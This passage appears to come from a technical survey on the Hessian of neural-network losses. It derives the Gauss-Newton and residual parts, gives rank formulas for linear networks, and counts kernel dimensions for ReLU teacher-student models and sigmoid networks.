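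This is good evidence that formulas from convex theory can predict how the loss responds to the step size. It is weaker evidence about the Hessian, because the fitted numbers no longer have their original meaning. Bu and colleagues also note that the theory does not need convexity everywhere. It is enough that, at each point w that training visits, L(w) − L(u) is at most the inner product of the gradient at w with w − u, for every u that is a minimizer or another point that training visits. A loss can satisfy these conditions along the whole path and still curve downward in directions that training does not take.

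## The two parts of the Hessian and how their rank is counted

The squared error and most other common losses are convex in the network's output, so any downward curvature in the weights must come from how the output depends on them. The Hessian splits into two parts, one for each effect. The Gauss-Newton part contains only first derivatives of the output and never contributes downward curvature. The residual part contains the output's second derivatives, multiplied by the prediction errors. For linear networks, the rank of the Gauss-Newton part can be counted by hand.

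### Deriving the split

Take one training example and a network with a single output f(w), where w stands for all the weights. The loss is ℓ(f(w)), where ℓ measures the error for this example's target. By the chain rule, its gradient is ℓ′(f)∇f. Both factors depend on the weights, so differentiating again takes the product rule:

H = ℓ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The first term is the Gauss-Newton part. The second is the residual part, and ∇²f in it is the output's own Hessian. With C outputs, the gradients of the outputs form the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, and the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs form a C × C matrix B. The formula becomes

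H = JᵀBJ + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c.

For a whole dataset, each part is an average over the examples. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) call the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian.

For the two-weight loss (ab − t)²/2, the gradient of the output is (b, a), and the split is

H = [ b², ab ; ab, a² ] + (ab − t) [ 0, 1 ; 1, 0 ].

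The Gauss-Newton part has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b² for any target t. The residual part has eigenvalues ab − t and t − ab, so it curves downward in one direction whenever the network's output ab differs from t. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, note that the Gauss-Newton part is the Hessian the loss would have if every target equaled the network's current output. In this example, setting t = ab removes the residual part and leaves the Gauss-Newton part unchanged.

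### Signs of the two parts

Along a direction u in weight space, the Gauss-Newton part has curvature (Ju)ᵀB(Ju), where Ju is the first-order change in the outputs. If ℓ is convex in the outputs, B has no negative eigenvalues, so this curvature is never negative. For squared error, B is the identity matrix and the curvature is |Ju|². For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the softmax function turns the network's C output scores into probabilities p₁, …, p_C by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The curvature is the variance of a number that equals entry c of Ju with probability p_c, and a variance cannot be negative.

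The hinge loss has ℓ″ = 0 wherever its second derivative exists, so its Hessian consists of the residual part alone. For a ReLU network, ∇²f has a zero diagonal inside each region, and so does the residual part. The residual part is therefore either zero or has eigenvalues of both signs, with squared error as well as hinge loss. The Gauss-Newton part is positive semidefinite, so any negative eigenvalue of the full Hessian comes from the residual part.

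At an exact fit with squared error, every prediction error is zero, so the residual part of the Hessian is zero. The residual part can also be zero when individual errors are not. In a linear network, it depends on the errors only through a matrix Ω, the average of the error vector times the transposed input. At the best linear fit to noisy data, these products cancel in the average, so Ω is zero.

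Cross-entropy with a single class label for each example has no exact fit at finite weights, because softmax probabilities stay strictly between 0 and 1. The expected loss, however, averages over the whole data distribution instead of a training set, so if the network outputs the true class probabilities, the errors for each input average to zero over the random labels. Arjevani (2026) proves in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the Hessian of the expected loss then equals its Gauss-Newton part.

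The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. In a ReLU network, averaging the Hessians of individual samples, as automatic differentiation does, therefore need not give the Hessian of the expected loss, however many samples there are. Arjevani gives the example of max(0, X − w), where X is a standard normal variable. For almost every value of X, its second derivative in w is zero, but its average over X curves upward, with a second derivative of about 0.40 at w = 0. In a network's expected loss, the kinks of the output contribute to the residual part, so this discrepancy also disappears at an exact fit.

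### The bound from the number of samples

Each example contributes a matrix JᵀBJ to the Gauss-Newton part, and its rank is at most C because B has only C rows. For N examples, the rank of the Gauss-Newton part is therefore at most NC, the number of target values. Liu and colleagues give the same bound for the whole Hessian at an exact fit.

Once NC exceeds the number of weights, the bound gives no information about the rank, but the kernel is often still large. Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 50,000 training images, NC is 500,000, more than the number of weights. Without the hidden ReLUs, however, the Gauss-Newton part has at most 27,648 nonzero eigenvalues, which is 3,072 inputs times nine outputs, because cross-entropy makes one of the ten outputs redundant. Singh and colleagues found that earlier bounds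 proportional to NC exceeded the number of weights in a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units.

Arjevani stresses that large kernels also appear in the expected loss, where the number of samples is effectively infinite. For a network with one output and squared error, the Gauss-Newton curvature along a direction u is the average over inputs of (Σ_k u_k ∂f/∂w_k)². It is zero only if this sum is zero for almost every input. The rank is therefore the number of derivatives ∂f/∂w_k that are linearly independent as functions of the input, and more data cannot raise it above that number.

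In one of Arjevani's examples, the network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each and two outputs. Only the hidden layers have biases, so there are 16 parameters. The network classifies points from two round Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Arjevani identifies a family of weights that give the true class probabilities, and the Hessian of the expected loss there has only six nonzero eigenvalues. This is because, with cross-entropy and two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The 16 derivatives of that difference are all linear combinations of six functions: a constant, x₁ and x₂ on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the same three on the other side.

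### A linear network with one hidden layer

Linear networks allow a general count. Let the network compute W₂W₁x, with n inputs, m hidden units and C outputs, so that it has m(n + C) weights. Write P for the product W₂W₁, the matrix that maps inputs to outputs. If the weights change by dW₁ and dW₂, then to first order P changes by

dP = W₂ dW₁ + dW₂ W₁.

With squared error, the Gauss-Newton curvature along this change is the average of |dP x|² over the inputs. If the input covariance, the average of xxᵀ, has full rank n, the curvature is zero only when dP is zero. The rank of the Gauss-Newton part is therefore the dimension of the set of matrices dP that weight changes can produce.

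Let W₁ have rank r₁ and W₂ have rank r₂. The columns of W₂ dW₁ always lie in the column space of W₂, which has dimension r₂. The rows of dW₂ W₁ lie in the row space of W₁, which has dimension r₁. Choose coordinates in which these spaces are the first r₂ output directions and the first r₁ input directions. Then W₂ dW₁ can fill the top r₂ rows of dP with any numbers, and dW₂ W₁ can fill the first r₁ columns. Only the block with the remaining C − r₂ rows and n − r₁ columns is out of reach, so the rank is

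nC − (C − r₂)(n − r₁) = r₂n + r₁C − r₁r₂.

Singh and colleagues obtain the same formula from a lemma on the ranks of block matrices. If both factors have rank r, the formula simplifies to r(n + C − r). With n = 20 inputs and C = 3 outputs, this is 60, 42, 22 and 0 for r = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Kühn and Rosenow study a network of this size with 20 hidden units and therefore 460 weights. For random weights, W₁ has rank 20, W₂ has rank 3, and the Gauss-Newton part has 60 nonzero eigenvalues. The other 400 eigenvalues are zero because replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible 20 × 20 matrix M, which has 400 independent entries. With two hidden units, there are 46 weights and the Gauss-Newton part has rank 42. Its four zero eigenvalues match the four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix.

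The same formula shows why a low-rank target lowers the rank of the Hessian. Suppose the network fits a target matrix P exactly and its layers are balanced (W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ). Then W₁ and W₂ have the same rank as P. For a rank-1 target, the Hessian has rank 22, so 438 of its 460 eigenvalues are zero. For a zero target, the only balanced solution has all weights zero, and the Hessian is zero. The rank at a minimum is often interpreted as the effective number of parameters, or effective dimension, as in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026). By this measure, a rank-1 target uses 22 of the 60 parameters in the map from inputs to outputs.

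The eigenvalues change continuously even where the rank drops suddenly. If the inputs are whitened (their covariance is the identity matrix), every nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part is the sum of a squared singular value of W₂ and a squared singular value of W₁. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. There are 60 sums, one for each pairing of the three output directions with the 20 input directions, and a direction that a matrix does not reach contributes zero. In the two-weight network the only sum is a² + b².

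At a balanced minimum, the squared singular values of each layer equal the singular values of the target. If the target has three singular values and t₃ is the smallest, the Hessian has 17 eigenvalues equal to t₃ and one equal to 2t₃. When t₃ reaches zero, so do these 18 eigenvalues, and the rank falls from 60 to 42.

### One target, several ranks

Many pairs of factors have the same product, and they need not be balanced. Take a rank-1 target and a balanced solution in which a single hidden unit does all the work. Now give a second hidden unit some incoming weights in a new input direction but keep its outgoing weights at zero. The product is unchanged, so the loss is still at its minimum. However, changes to the second unit's outgoing weights now affect the output, and the Hessian gains two nonzero eigenvalues. If the second unit's incoming weight vector has length s and the inputs are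 whitened, both equal s². Other solutions for the same target have still higher ranks, as the formula shows for the network with 20 hidden units:

| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Rank of the Hessian | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 438 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 436 |
| 1 | 2 | 41 | 419 |
| 2 | 2 | 42 | 418 |
| 20 | 1 | 60 | 400 |

In the last row, the network's first layer is an invertible matrix, such as its random starting values, and only the second layer adapts to the target. The Hessian has the same rank there as for a target of rank 3. The rank therefore depends on the point in weight space, and a low-rank target makes low ranks possible but does not guarantee them. The smallest example is the two-weight loss with t = 0, whose Hessian has rank 0 at the origin and rank 1 at every other minimum.

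The starting weights affect which of these solutions training reaches. W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes how starting near the origin therefore keeps the layers nearly balanced, with nearly identical singular values. For a rank-1 target, such a start leads to a Hessian with 22 sizeable eigenvalues. The other 38 that could be nonzero are usually small but not exactly zero, because small random weights are not perfectly balanced. Starting with large random weights can leave many of those 38 large.

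### The rank before the network fits

Before the network fits the data, the residual part raises the rank. For the network with one hidden layer, the residual part's curvature along a weight change is twice the sum of the products of matching entries of dW₂ dW₁ and Ω. Each nonzero singular value σ of Ω contributes the eigenvalues σ and −σ, each repeated m times, so if Ω has rank s, the residual part has rank 2sm, with sm negative eigenvalues. The full Hessian has at most sm negative eigenvalues, and none is below minus the largest singular value of Ω.

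In the example with 20 hidden units, the residual part has rank 120 when Ω has rank 3. The Gauss-Newton part has rank 60, so the full Hessian has rank at most 180. Singh and colleagues found that the rank at random starting weights is slightly lower because the two parts overlap. Their formula gives 171 here. During successful training, Ω goes to zero, so the rank falls from 171 to 60, or to 22 if the target has rank 1 and the layers end up balanced.

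In finite training time, the weights only approach the fall in rank. Singh and colleagues prove that gradient flow preserves the rank of each weight matrix at every finite time, assuming that all the matrices are square, the layers start balanced and the inputs of each class average to zero. In their experiments, the ranks also stayed constant with rectangular matrices and nonlinear units.

### Deeper linear networks

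With L weight matrices, the change in the product P is a sum of L terms, one for each layer. In the term for layer l, the change dW_l stands between the product of the layers after it and the product of the layers before it. Singh and colleagues assume that each weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, as random matrices do with probability 1. Let q be the smallest of the number of inputs n, the number of outputs C and the widths of the hidden layers, and let the input covariance have full rank. They prove that the Gauss-Newton part has rank exactly

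q(n + C − q).

The narrowest layer, of width q, limits the rank. Layers before it can change P only within a fixed q-dimensional space of output directions, and layers after it only within a fixed q-dimensional space of input directions. These are the same constraints as with one hidden layer, so the count is the same. A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 3 outputs has 860 weights, but its Gauss-Newton part still has rank 60. Narrowing either hidden layer to two units lowers the rank to 42. If the inputs span only some of the n directions, the number of directions they span replaces n in the formula. When the inputs average to zero, biases raise the rank by at most C, because the output biases can shift each output.

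The assumption about the ranks of the weight matrices matters more in deep networks than with one hidden layer. For example, the product abc equals 0 at a = c = 1 and b = 0, where it fits a target of zero. Changing a or c alone has no effect there, but changing b does, so the Hessian of the loss has rank 1. Counting only the first and last layers would give 0.

For the residual part, Singh and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2qM + 2qs − Lq², where M is the total number of hidden units and q is now also capped by s, the rank of Ω. Adding the two parts gives an upper bound for the whole Hessian, and in their experiments its rank was always slightly smaller:

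2qM − Lq² + q(n + C).

For the network with 860 weights, the bound is 291 and the formula gives 282. Equivalently, the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of weights in the smaller network obtained by subtracting q from the width of every layer, including the inputs and outputs. Here the smaller network has layers of 17, 17, 17 and 0 units and therefore 578 weights, which is 860 − 282.

The rank of the whole Hessian grows with the sum of the hidden widths, while the number of weights grows with the products of the widths of neighbouring layers. Doubling both hidden layers to 40 units each raises the number of weights from 860 to 2,520, but the rank of the whole Hessian rises only from 282 to 522, and the rank of the Gauss-Newton part stays at 60.

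Singh and colleagues tested the formulas by computing full Hessians in high-precision arithmetic for image datasets scaled down to 64 input dimensions. The predicted ranks matched the computed ranks exactly for several widths, depths, losses and initialization schemes. They also matched for every number of training samples, because adding samples changes the rank only until they span all the directions in the data.

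With ReLU or tanh units, many of the linear network's zero eigenvalues become tiny but nonzero, so the exact rank is much higher. The linear formula still gives the number of non-negligible eigenvalues. For the ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only as many eigenvectors as the formula predicts reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. Singh and colleagues prove only a much weaker result for ReLUs. At an exact fit with one hidden layer, and under a mild condition on the data, the rank is at most the number of active hidden units times n + C − 1. For n = 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and C = 3 outputs, this bound is 440 out of a possible 460. It accounts only for the one flat direction per unit that comes from rescaling the unit's incoming and outgoing weights against each other.

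### How depth spaces the nonzero eigenvalues

Depth does not change the rank of the Gauss-Newton part as long as the narrowest layer stays the same, but it changes the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, isolate this effect by making the data as even as possible. The inputs are whitened, and the target has r singular values equal to 1 and no others. The layers start balanced, aligned with the target, and with r equal nonzero singular values each. Once the network fits the target, the Hessian has only two distinct nonzero eigenvalues:

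- L, repeated r² times
- 1, repeated r(n + C − 2r) times

Together these make r(n + C − r) nonzero eigenvalues, the same number as with one hidden layer. The larger eigenvalue belongs to changes of P that connect the r input directions the network already uses with the r output directions it already produces. All L layers can make such a change, and their contributions to the curvature add up. Only the first layer can make a change that involves a new input direction, since the later layers never receive that direction, and only the last layer can produce a new output direction.

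In a simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and a target of rank 4, Deng and colleagues found 16 large eigenvalues and 72 smaller ones, with the large ones about 3 times the size of the smaller ones. When they repeated the experiment with two to seven layers and a tanh function after each layer, this ratio still followed the number of layers. The result shows that a gap between large and small eigenvalues can appear without uneven data, although other researchers often attribute the gap to the input covariance. It does not show that depth is the main cause in real networks, whose data is usually very uneven.

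Depth also affects how quickly eigenvalues shrink as the target approaches low rank. In a balanced network with L layers and whitened inputs, a small singular value t of the target produces eigenvalues of size t^(2−2/L) in the directions that only one layer can reach. For t = 0.01, this is 0.01 with two layers, about 0.002 with three and about 0.0003 with ten, although the exact rank is the same in all three cases.

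### Cross-entropy and shifts of the output scores

Cross-entropy is another source of zero eigenvalues because it depends only on the differences between the output scores. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum, so the probabilities and the loss do not change.

If the last layer is fully connected, adding a number α to all C weights that leave one unit of the last hidden layer changes every class score by α times that unit's activation. This change varies between inputs, but for each input it is the same for all classes, so the loss stays constant. Each of the h units in the last hidden layer gives one such direction in weight space, and these directions are independent because they involve different weights. If the output layer has biases, adding a constant to all of them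 gives one more.

Unlike most flat directions, these directions lie in the kernel of the Hessian at every point. If e is one of them, then L(w + αe) = L(w) for all weights w and all α. Differentiating with respect to w shows that the gradient is also the same at both points, and differentiating that equality with respect to α gives He = 0. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) states this result for shifts of the weights that feed a softmax. Arjevani concludes that the Hessian has at least h zero eigenvalues, whether or not the gradient is zero. Kühn and Rosenow's network for CIFAR-10 has 128 units in its last hidden layer, so its Hessian has at least 128 zero eigenvalues throughout training.

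Rescaling the weights in neighbouring layers is different because its direction in weight space depends on the weights. Kühn and Rosenow show that differentiating this symmetry leaves an extra term that contains the gradient. This term vanishes only at critical points. For the two-weight loss with t = 1, the curvature along the rescaling direction is 0 on the valley floor but 0.19 at a = b = 0.9.

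Weight decay of strength d removes the score-shift directions from the kernel by raising their eigenvalues from 0 to d. Squared error has no such directions, because shifting all the outputs changes the errors.

With cross-entropy loss, the rank formulas for linear networks use C − 1 instead of C, and they use the rank of W₂ after subtracting the average of its rows from each row. Kühn and Rosenow check this for the network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, using 32,768 random inputs. Adding a softmax reduces the number of nonzero eigenvalues at the minimum from 60 to 40. The sample bound also falls from NC to N(C − 1).

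## Target weights that lower the rank

In a linear network, a low-rank target makes a low-rank Hessian possible. ReLU networks behave differently because each neuron is active for half of all possible inputs, and the direction of its weight vector determines which half. Overlap between different neurons' halves lowers the rank. Teacher-student problems, in which a student network learns to reproduce targets produced by a fixed teacher network, allow an exact count of the rank.

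Suppose the teacher has k ReLU neurons with nonzero weight vectors v₁, …, v_k, each with d entries, where d is at least 2. The student has the same number of neurons, with weight vectors w₁, …, w_k. Neither network has biases, all output weights stay at 1, and the inputs x follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The loss is

L = ½ E[(Σ max(0, w_i·x) − Σ max(0, v_i·x))²],

where E is the average over inputs. The student fits the teacher exactly when w_i = v_i for every i.

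### The Hessian at the teacher's weights

Averaging over a continuous range of inputs smooths the kinks of the ReLUs. Safran and colleagues prove that this loss has continuous second derivatives wherever no student weight vector is zero. At the teacher's weights every error is zero, so the Hessian equals its Gauss-Newton part. The derivative of a neuron's output with respect to its weights is x if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. So the d × d block of the Hessian for neurons i and j is the average of xxᵀ over all inputs, counting xxᵀ as zero unless x turns on both neurons.

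If the weight vectors change by h₁, …, h_k, the output changes to first order by

D(x) = the sum of h_i·x over the neurons that x turns on,

and the curvature along this change is E[D(x)²]. The kernel consists of the changes for which D(x) is zero for almost every input. The lengths of the target vectors play no role, because they do not affect which neurons an input turns on.

Every diagonal block equals half the identity matrix, because the inputs x and −x are equally likely, exactly one of them turns the neuron on, and both have the same xxᵀ. The average of xxᵀ over all inputs is the identity.

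### Two targets at an angle θ

For two neurons, only the off-diagonal block M remains to be found. In the plane of the two target vectors, the direction of x is uniformly random and its squared length averages 2. Both neurons are on when x points into a sector of width π − θ, centred on the unit vector m halfway between the targets. The curvature of M along m is therefore

(1/π) ∫ cos²φ dφ = (π − θ + sin θ)/(2π),

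where φ runs from −(π − θ)/2 to (π − θ)/2. The direction in the plane perpendicular to m has sin²φ in the integral, which gives (π − θ − sin θ)/(2π). Each of the d − 2 directions outside the plane gives (π − θ)/(2π), the probability that both neurons are on.

If e is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ, then the change (e, e) has eigenvalue ½ + μ in the full Hessian and (e, −e) has ½ − μ. The smallest eigenvalue comes from (m, −m):

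½ − (π − θ + sin θ)/(2π) = (θ − sin θ)/(2π).

| Angle between the targets | Smallest eigenvalue | Rank out of 2d |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | d |
| 30° | 0.0038 | 2d |
| 60° | 0.029 | 2d |
| 90° | 0.091 | 2d |
| 180° | 0.5 | 2d |

The rank drops only at θ = 0°, but the smallest eigenvalue is already very small at 30°. The change (m, −m) adds a small multiple of m to one weight vector and subtracts it from the other, so the effects cancel for every input that turns on both neurons. Only inputs that turn on exactly one neuron contribute to the eigenvalue. When θ is small, these inputs are rare, and m·x is small because they are nearly perpendicular to m. Their rarity contributes one factor of θ and (m·x)² contributes two more, so the eigenvalue is approximately θ³/(12π) for small angles, or 0.00014 at 10°.

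Adding neurons cannot raise the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. Changing the weights of only two neurons gives the same curvature however many others there are, so the smallest eigenvalue of a larger Hessian is at most that of any pair. For example, if twenty target weights are spread evenly over half a circle, neighboring targets are 9° apart. The Hessian has full rank, but its smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.0001.

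### Perpendicular targets

At 90° the formula gives 1/4 − 1/(2π). Safran and colleagues prove that this number is a lower bound on all the eigenvalues for any number of perpendicular target vectors of length 1. (They write the loss without the factor ½, but their Hessian formulas are for the loss with it.) The off-diagonal blocks are then

I/4 + (v_i v_jᵀ + v_j v_iᵀ)/(2π),

and the proof splits the Hessian accordingly. One matrix has I/2 in its diagonal blocks and I/4 in the others, and its smallest eigenvalue is 1/4. The other holds the terms with v_i v_jᵀ, and its smallest eigenvalue is −1/(2π). The smallest eigenvalue of a sum is at least the sum of the smallest eigenvalues.

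The bound is exact. Let h_i = v_i + v_j and h_j = −(v_i + v_j) for one pair of neurons, and leave the other neurons unchanged. Multiplying this change by either matrix shows that it is an eigenvector of both, with the smallest eigenvalue of each. The k(k − 1)/2 changes of this kind, one for each pair, are linearly independent.

Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, derive all the eigenvalues for perpendicular targets when d = k and k is at least 6. Their derivation relies on symmetry: reordering the neurons and the input coordinates leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian reduces to a few repeated blocks. The eigenvalue 1/4 − 1/(2π) occurs k(k − 1)/2 times, and another k(k − 3)/2 eigenvalues equal 1/4 + 1/(2π), about 0.41. The largest eigenvalues grow like k/4. The smallest does not shrink as the network grows, but the ratio of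 the largest to the smallest rises by about 2.75 with each added neuron.

### Counting the rank for any targets

For arbitrary targets, the rank follows from how D(x) behaves where neurons switch on and off. The boundary of a neuron is the set of inputs with v_i·x = 0. Two neurons share a boundary exactly when their target vectors point in the same or opposite directions. For each boundary, let v be a vector perpendicular to it, let P be the sum of the changes h_i over the neurons whose targets point along v, and let Q be the sum over those whose targets point along −v. Together these neurons contribute P·x to D(x) where v·x > 0 and Q·x where v·x < 0.

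Suppose the changes lie in the kernel, so D(x) is zero almost everywhere. The argument has three steps.

1. Cross one boundary at a point x₀ that lies on no other. Only the neurons of this boundary switch, so D jumps by (P − Q)·x₀. D is zero on both sides, so the jump is zero. This holds at almost every point of the boundary, so P − Q is perpendicular to the boundary and equals γv for some number γ.
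2. The contribution of these neurons is now Q·x + γ max(0, v·x). It is continuous, but its gradient with respect to x jumps by γv at the boundary, and nothing else in D has a kink there. Therefore γ = 0 and P = Q.
3. What is left of D(x) is the sum of Q·x over all boundaries. It is zero for every x only if the vectors Q add up to zero.

Conversely, any changes with P = Q at every boundary and with vectors Q that add up to zero give D(x) = 0. These conditions therefore describe the kernel completely, and the rank is the number of independent equations among them. Each boundary contributes d equations. If no target points along −v, then Q is an empty sum and the equations say P = 0. The condition that the vectors Q add up to zero contributes d more equations if at least one boundary has targets on both sides, and holds automatically otherwise. The result is

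rank = d × (number of distinct boundaries), plus d if any two targets are opposite.

| Targets (u and v not parallel) | Distinct boundaries | Rank | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, u | 2 | 2d | 2d |
| v, v | 1 | d | 2d |
| v, −v | 1 | 2d | 2d |
| v, v, −v | 1 | 2d | 3d |
| v, −v, u | 2 | 3d | 3d |
| v, −v, u, −u | 2 | 3d | 4d |
| three opposite pairs | 3 | 4d | 6d |

The Hessian has full rank exactly when no two target weights share a direction and at most one pair of directions is opposite. Each repetition of a direction lowers the rank by d, as does each opposite pair after the first.

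A second opposite pair lowers the rank because changes to the two pairs can cancel. Adding the same vector a to v and −v changes the output by a·x for every input, because every input turns on exactly one of the two neurons. Subtracting a from u and −u changes the output by −a·x, which cancels the first change. With only one pair, no other neurons can produce the linear function −a·x, so the change does not cancel.

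Checking neurons two at a time does not reveal this kind of degeneracy. If u and v are perpendicular, any two of v, −v, u and −u are 90° or 180° apart, and the Hessian for each pair alone has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 0.091. But for d = 2 and the targets (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the block formula gives an 8 × 8 Hessian with eigenvalues 0, 0.18, 0.82 and 1, each occurring twice, so its rank is 6, or 3d.

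### Kernel directions that are not flat

When two targets are both equal to v, the student can lengthen one weight vector to (1 + s)v and shorten the other to (1 − s)v without changing its output, which gives one flat direction. The other d − 1 kernel directions move the two weight vectors apart, to v + ta and v − ta, with a perpendicular to v. If v and a have length 1, the student's error for an input x is |t a·x| − |v·x| where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. For small positive t, the loss is about 2t³/(3π), which grows more slowly than any quadratic function. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, find the same cubic growth when two student neurons share one teacher neuron, in a network with absolute values instead of ReLUs.

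When the teacher's weight vectors form two opposite pairs, ±v and ±u, d of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero, but the minimum is still isolated. The teacher's output is |v·x| + |u·x|. All output weights are 1, so the kinks of the student's neurons cannot cancel each other, and to match the teacher, every student weight vector must lie along the line of v or the line of u. The output is also the same for x and −x, so the student's weight vectors must add up to zero. Since u and v are not parallel, the vectors along each line must add up to zero separately. This leaves only the teacher's own weight vectors, in some order.

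With three opposite pairs, flat directions can return. Suppose v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, as when the weights are the six corners of a regular hexagon. Then, for any s between −1 and 1, adding s·v_i to both neurons of each pair i changes the output by exactly s(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)·x, which is zero.

### Solutions other than the teacher's weights

Zhou and colleagues note that a ReLU student can reach zero loss with a neuron whose direction matches no teacher neuron. If some of the target vectors add up to zero, reversing all of those vectors leaves the output unchanged. This is because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so the outputs before and after differ by the dot product of the vectors' sum with the input, which is zero. For example, if the targets v₁, v₂ and v₃ have equal length and are at 120° to each other, the student can use −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃ instead.

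Such solutions can have different Hessian ranks, so, as in linear networks, the target function alone does not determine the rank. Suppose we add a fourth target, −v₁, to these three vectors. The teacher's weights then include one opposite pair and define three boundaries, so the Hessian there has the full rank of 4d. Reversing the first three vectors gives −v₁, −v₂, −v₃ and −v₁, which computes the same function but uses one direction twice, so the rank is 3d. Safran and colleagues prove that the rank cannot vary in this way when the targets are perpendicular, because the only exact solutions are then the teacher's weight vectors in some order.

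### Dependence on the activation function

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, bound the smallest eigenvalue for many activation functions φ and for target vectors that need not be perpendicular. Like the calculations above, their theorem fixes the output weights at the teacher's values. With output weights of 1 or −1, the lower bound is a constant times

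ρ / (κ²λ).

The numbers κ and λ measure how close the target vectors are to linear dependence. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of target vectors, and λ is the product of all k singular values divided by the k-th power of the smallest. Both equal 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length and become infinite for linearly dependent ones.

The number ρ depends on the activation function φ and is the smallest of three expressions. One of them is the variance of the slope φ′(z), for a standard normal z, that remains after subtracting the best straight-line fit. This remaining variance is zero when φ is linear, since the slope is constant, and when φ(z) = z², since the slope is 2z, so the bound is uninformative in both cases. The Hessians of these networks are in fact rank-deficient. With a linear φ, only the sum of the weight vectors affects the output,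 so the rank is d. With φ(z) = z², the output is the squared length of the vector of the k dot products w_i·x, so rotating this vector does not change the output. For k linearly independent targets, these rotations account for k(k − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues.

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. Subtracting the 1/(2π) explained by the straight line leaves 1/4 − 1/(2π). The other two expressions have the same value, so ρ also equals it, and this is the smallest eigenvalue for perpendicular targets.

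For two targets of length 1 at an angle θ of at most 90°, κ and λ both equal 1/tan(θ/2), so the bound is proportional to tan³(θ/2). For small angles, it therefore shrinks with the cube of the angle, as the exact eigenvalue does. Beyond 90°, the bound decreases again because the singular values are the same for the targets v and u as for v and −u. It reaches zero at 180°, where the exact eigenvalue is 0.5.

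For ReLUs and the expected loss, the Hessian can be positive definite even when the target vectors are linearly dependent, contrary to a remark by Zhong and colleagues. Their remark does hold for a repeated target. Three targets at 120° in a plane are linearly dependent, but they have three different boundaries and no opposite pair, so the rank is 3d, which is full. The smallest eigenvalue is 1/3 − √3/(2π), about 0.058, and corresponds to turning all three weight vectors by the same angle. The rank can also be full with more targets than input dimensions, a case that Zhong and colleagues exclude.

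Leaky ReLUs connect the linear case to the ReLU. Let the slope be 1 for positive inputs and 1 − ε for negative ones, so that ε = 0 is linear and ε = 1 is a ReLU. For the change (m, −m) in two neurons, D(x) is now ε times its value for ReLUs, so the eigenvalue is

ε²(θ − sin θ)/(2π).

The rank is therefore full for every ε above 0, but near-linear networks have eigenvalues very close to zero. Kühn and Rosenow found the same ε² growth in a leaky-ReLU student with 20 inputs, three outputs, and output weights that also count as parameters. In a network with one more layer, the growth followed ε² only approximately as ε approached 1.

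### Redundant neurons in sigmoid and tanh networks

An exact condition for networks with S-shaped activation functions is older. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied the Fisher information matrix, which for squared error is the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian up to a constant factor. He needed to invert this matrix in order to choose informative training inputs, and a singular matrix has no inverse. The network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and every weight and bias is trainable. If the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, the matrix is singular exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

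- the input weights of some unit are all zero
- the output weights of some unit are all zero
- two units have the same input weights and bias, or input weights and bias that are exactly opposite

In the cases with zero weights, the unit adds either a constant, which the output bias can also supply, or nothing. In the remaining case, one unit can replace the two, because the sigmoid of −z is 1 minus the sigmoid of z. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives the same conditions for tanh units, where tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

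In a tanh student without biases and with output weights of 1, a pair of opposite weights v and −v lowers the rank of the Hessian by d. The two outputs cancel for every input whatever v is, so any change to v that keeps the two weights opposite leaves the loss unchanged, which gives d flat directions. In a ReLU student, the pair computes |v·x|, which depends on v, and the Hessian has full rank.

Fukumizu concludes that a singular matrix always means a redundant unit, one that can be removed without changing the function. This is not true of ReLU networks without biases. With target weights v, −v, u and −u, the Hessian is degenerate, but no three ReLU neurons can compute |v·x| + |u·x|, even with free output weights. Each of the two boundaries, v·x = 0 and u·x = 0, needs at least one neuron, and the third neuron must share one of them because it would otherwise add another kink. The other boundary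 then has a single neuron, which adds a linear term along its weight vector that the other two neurons cannot cancel.

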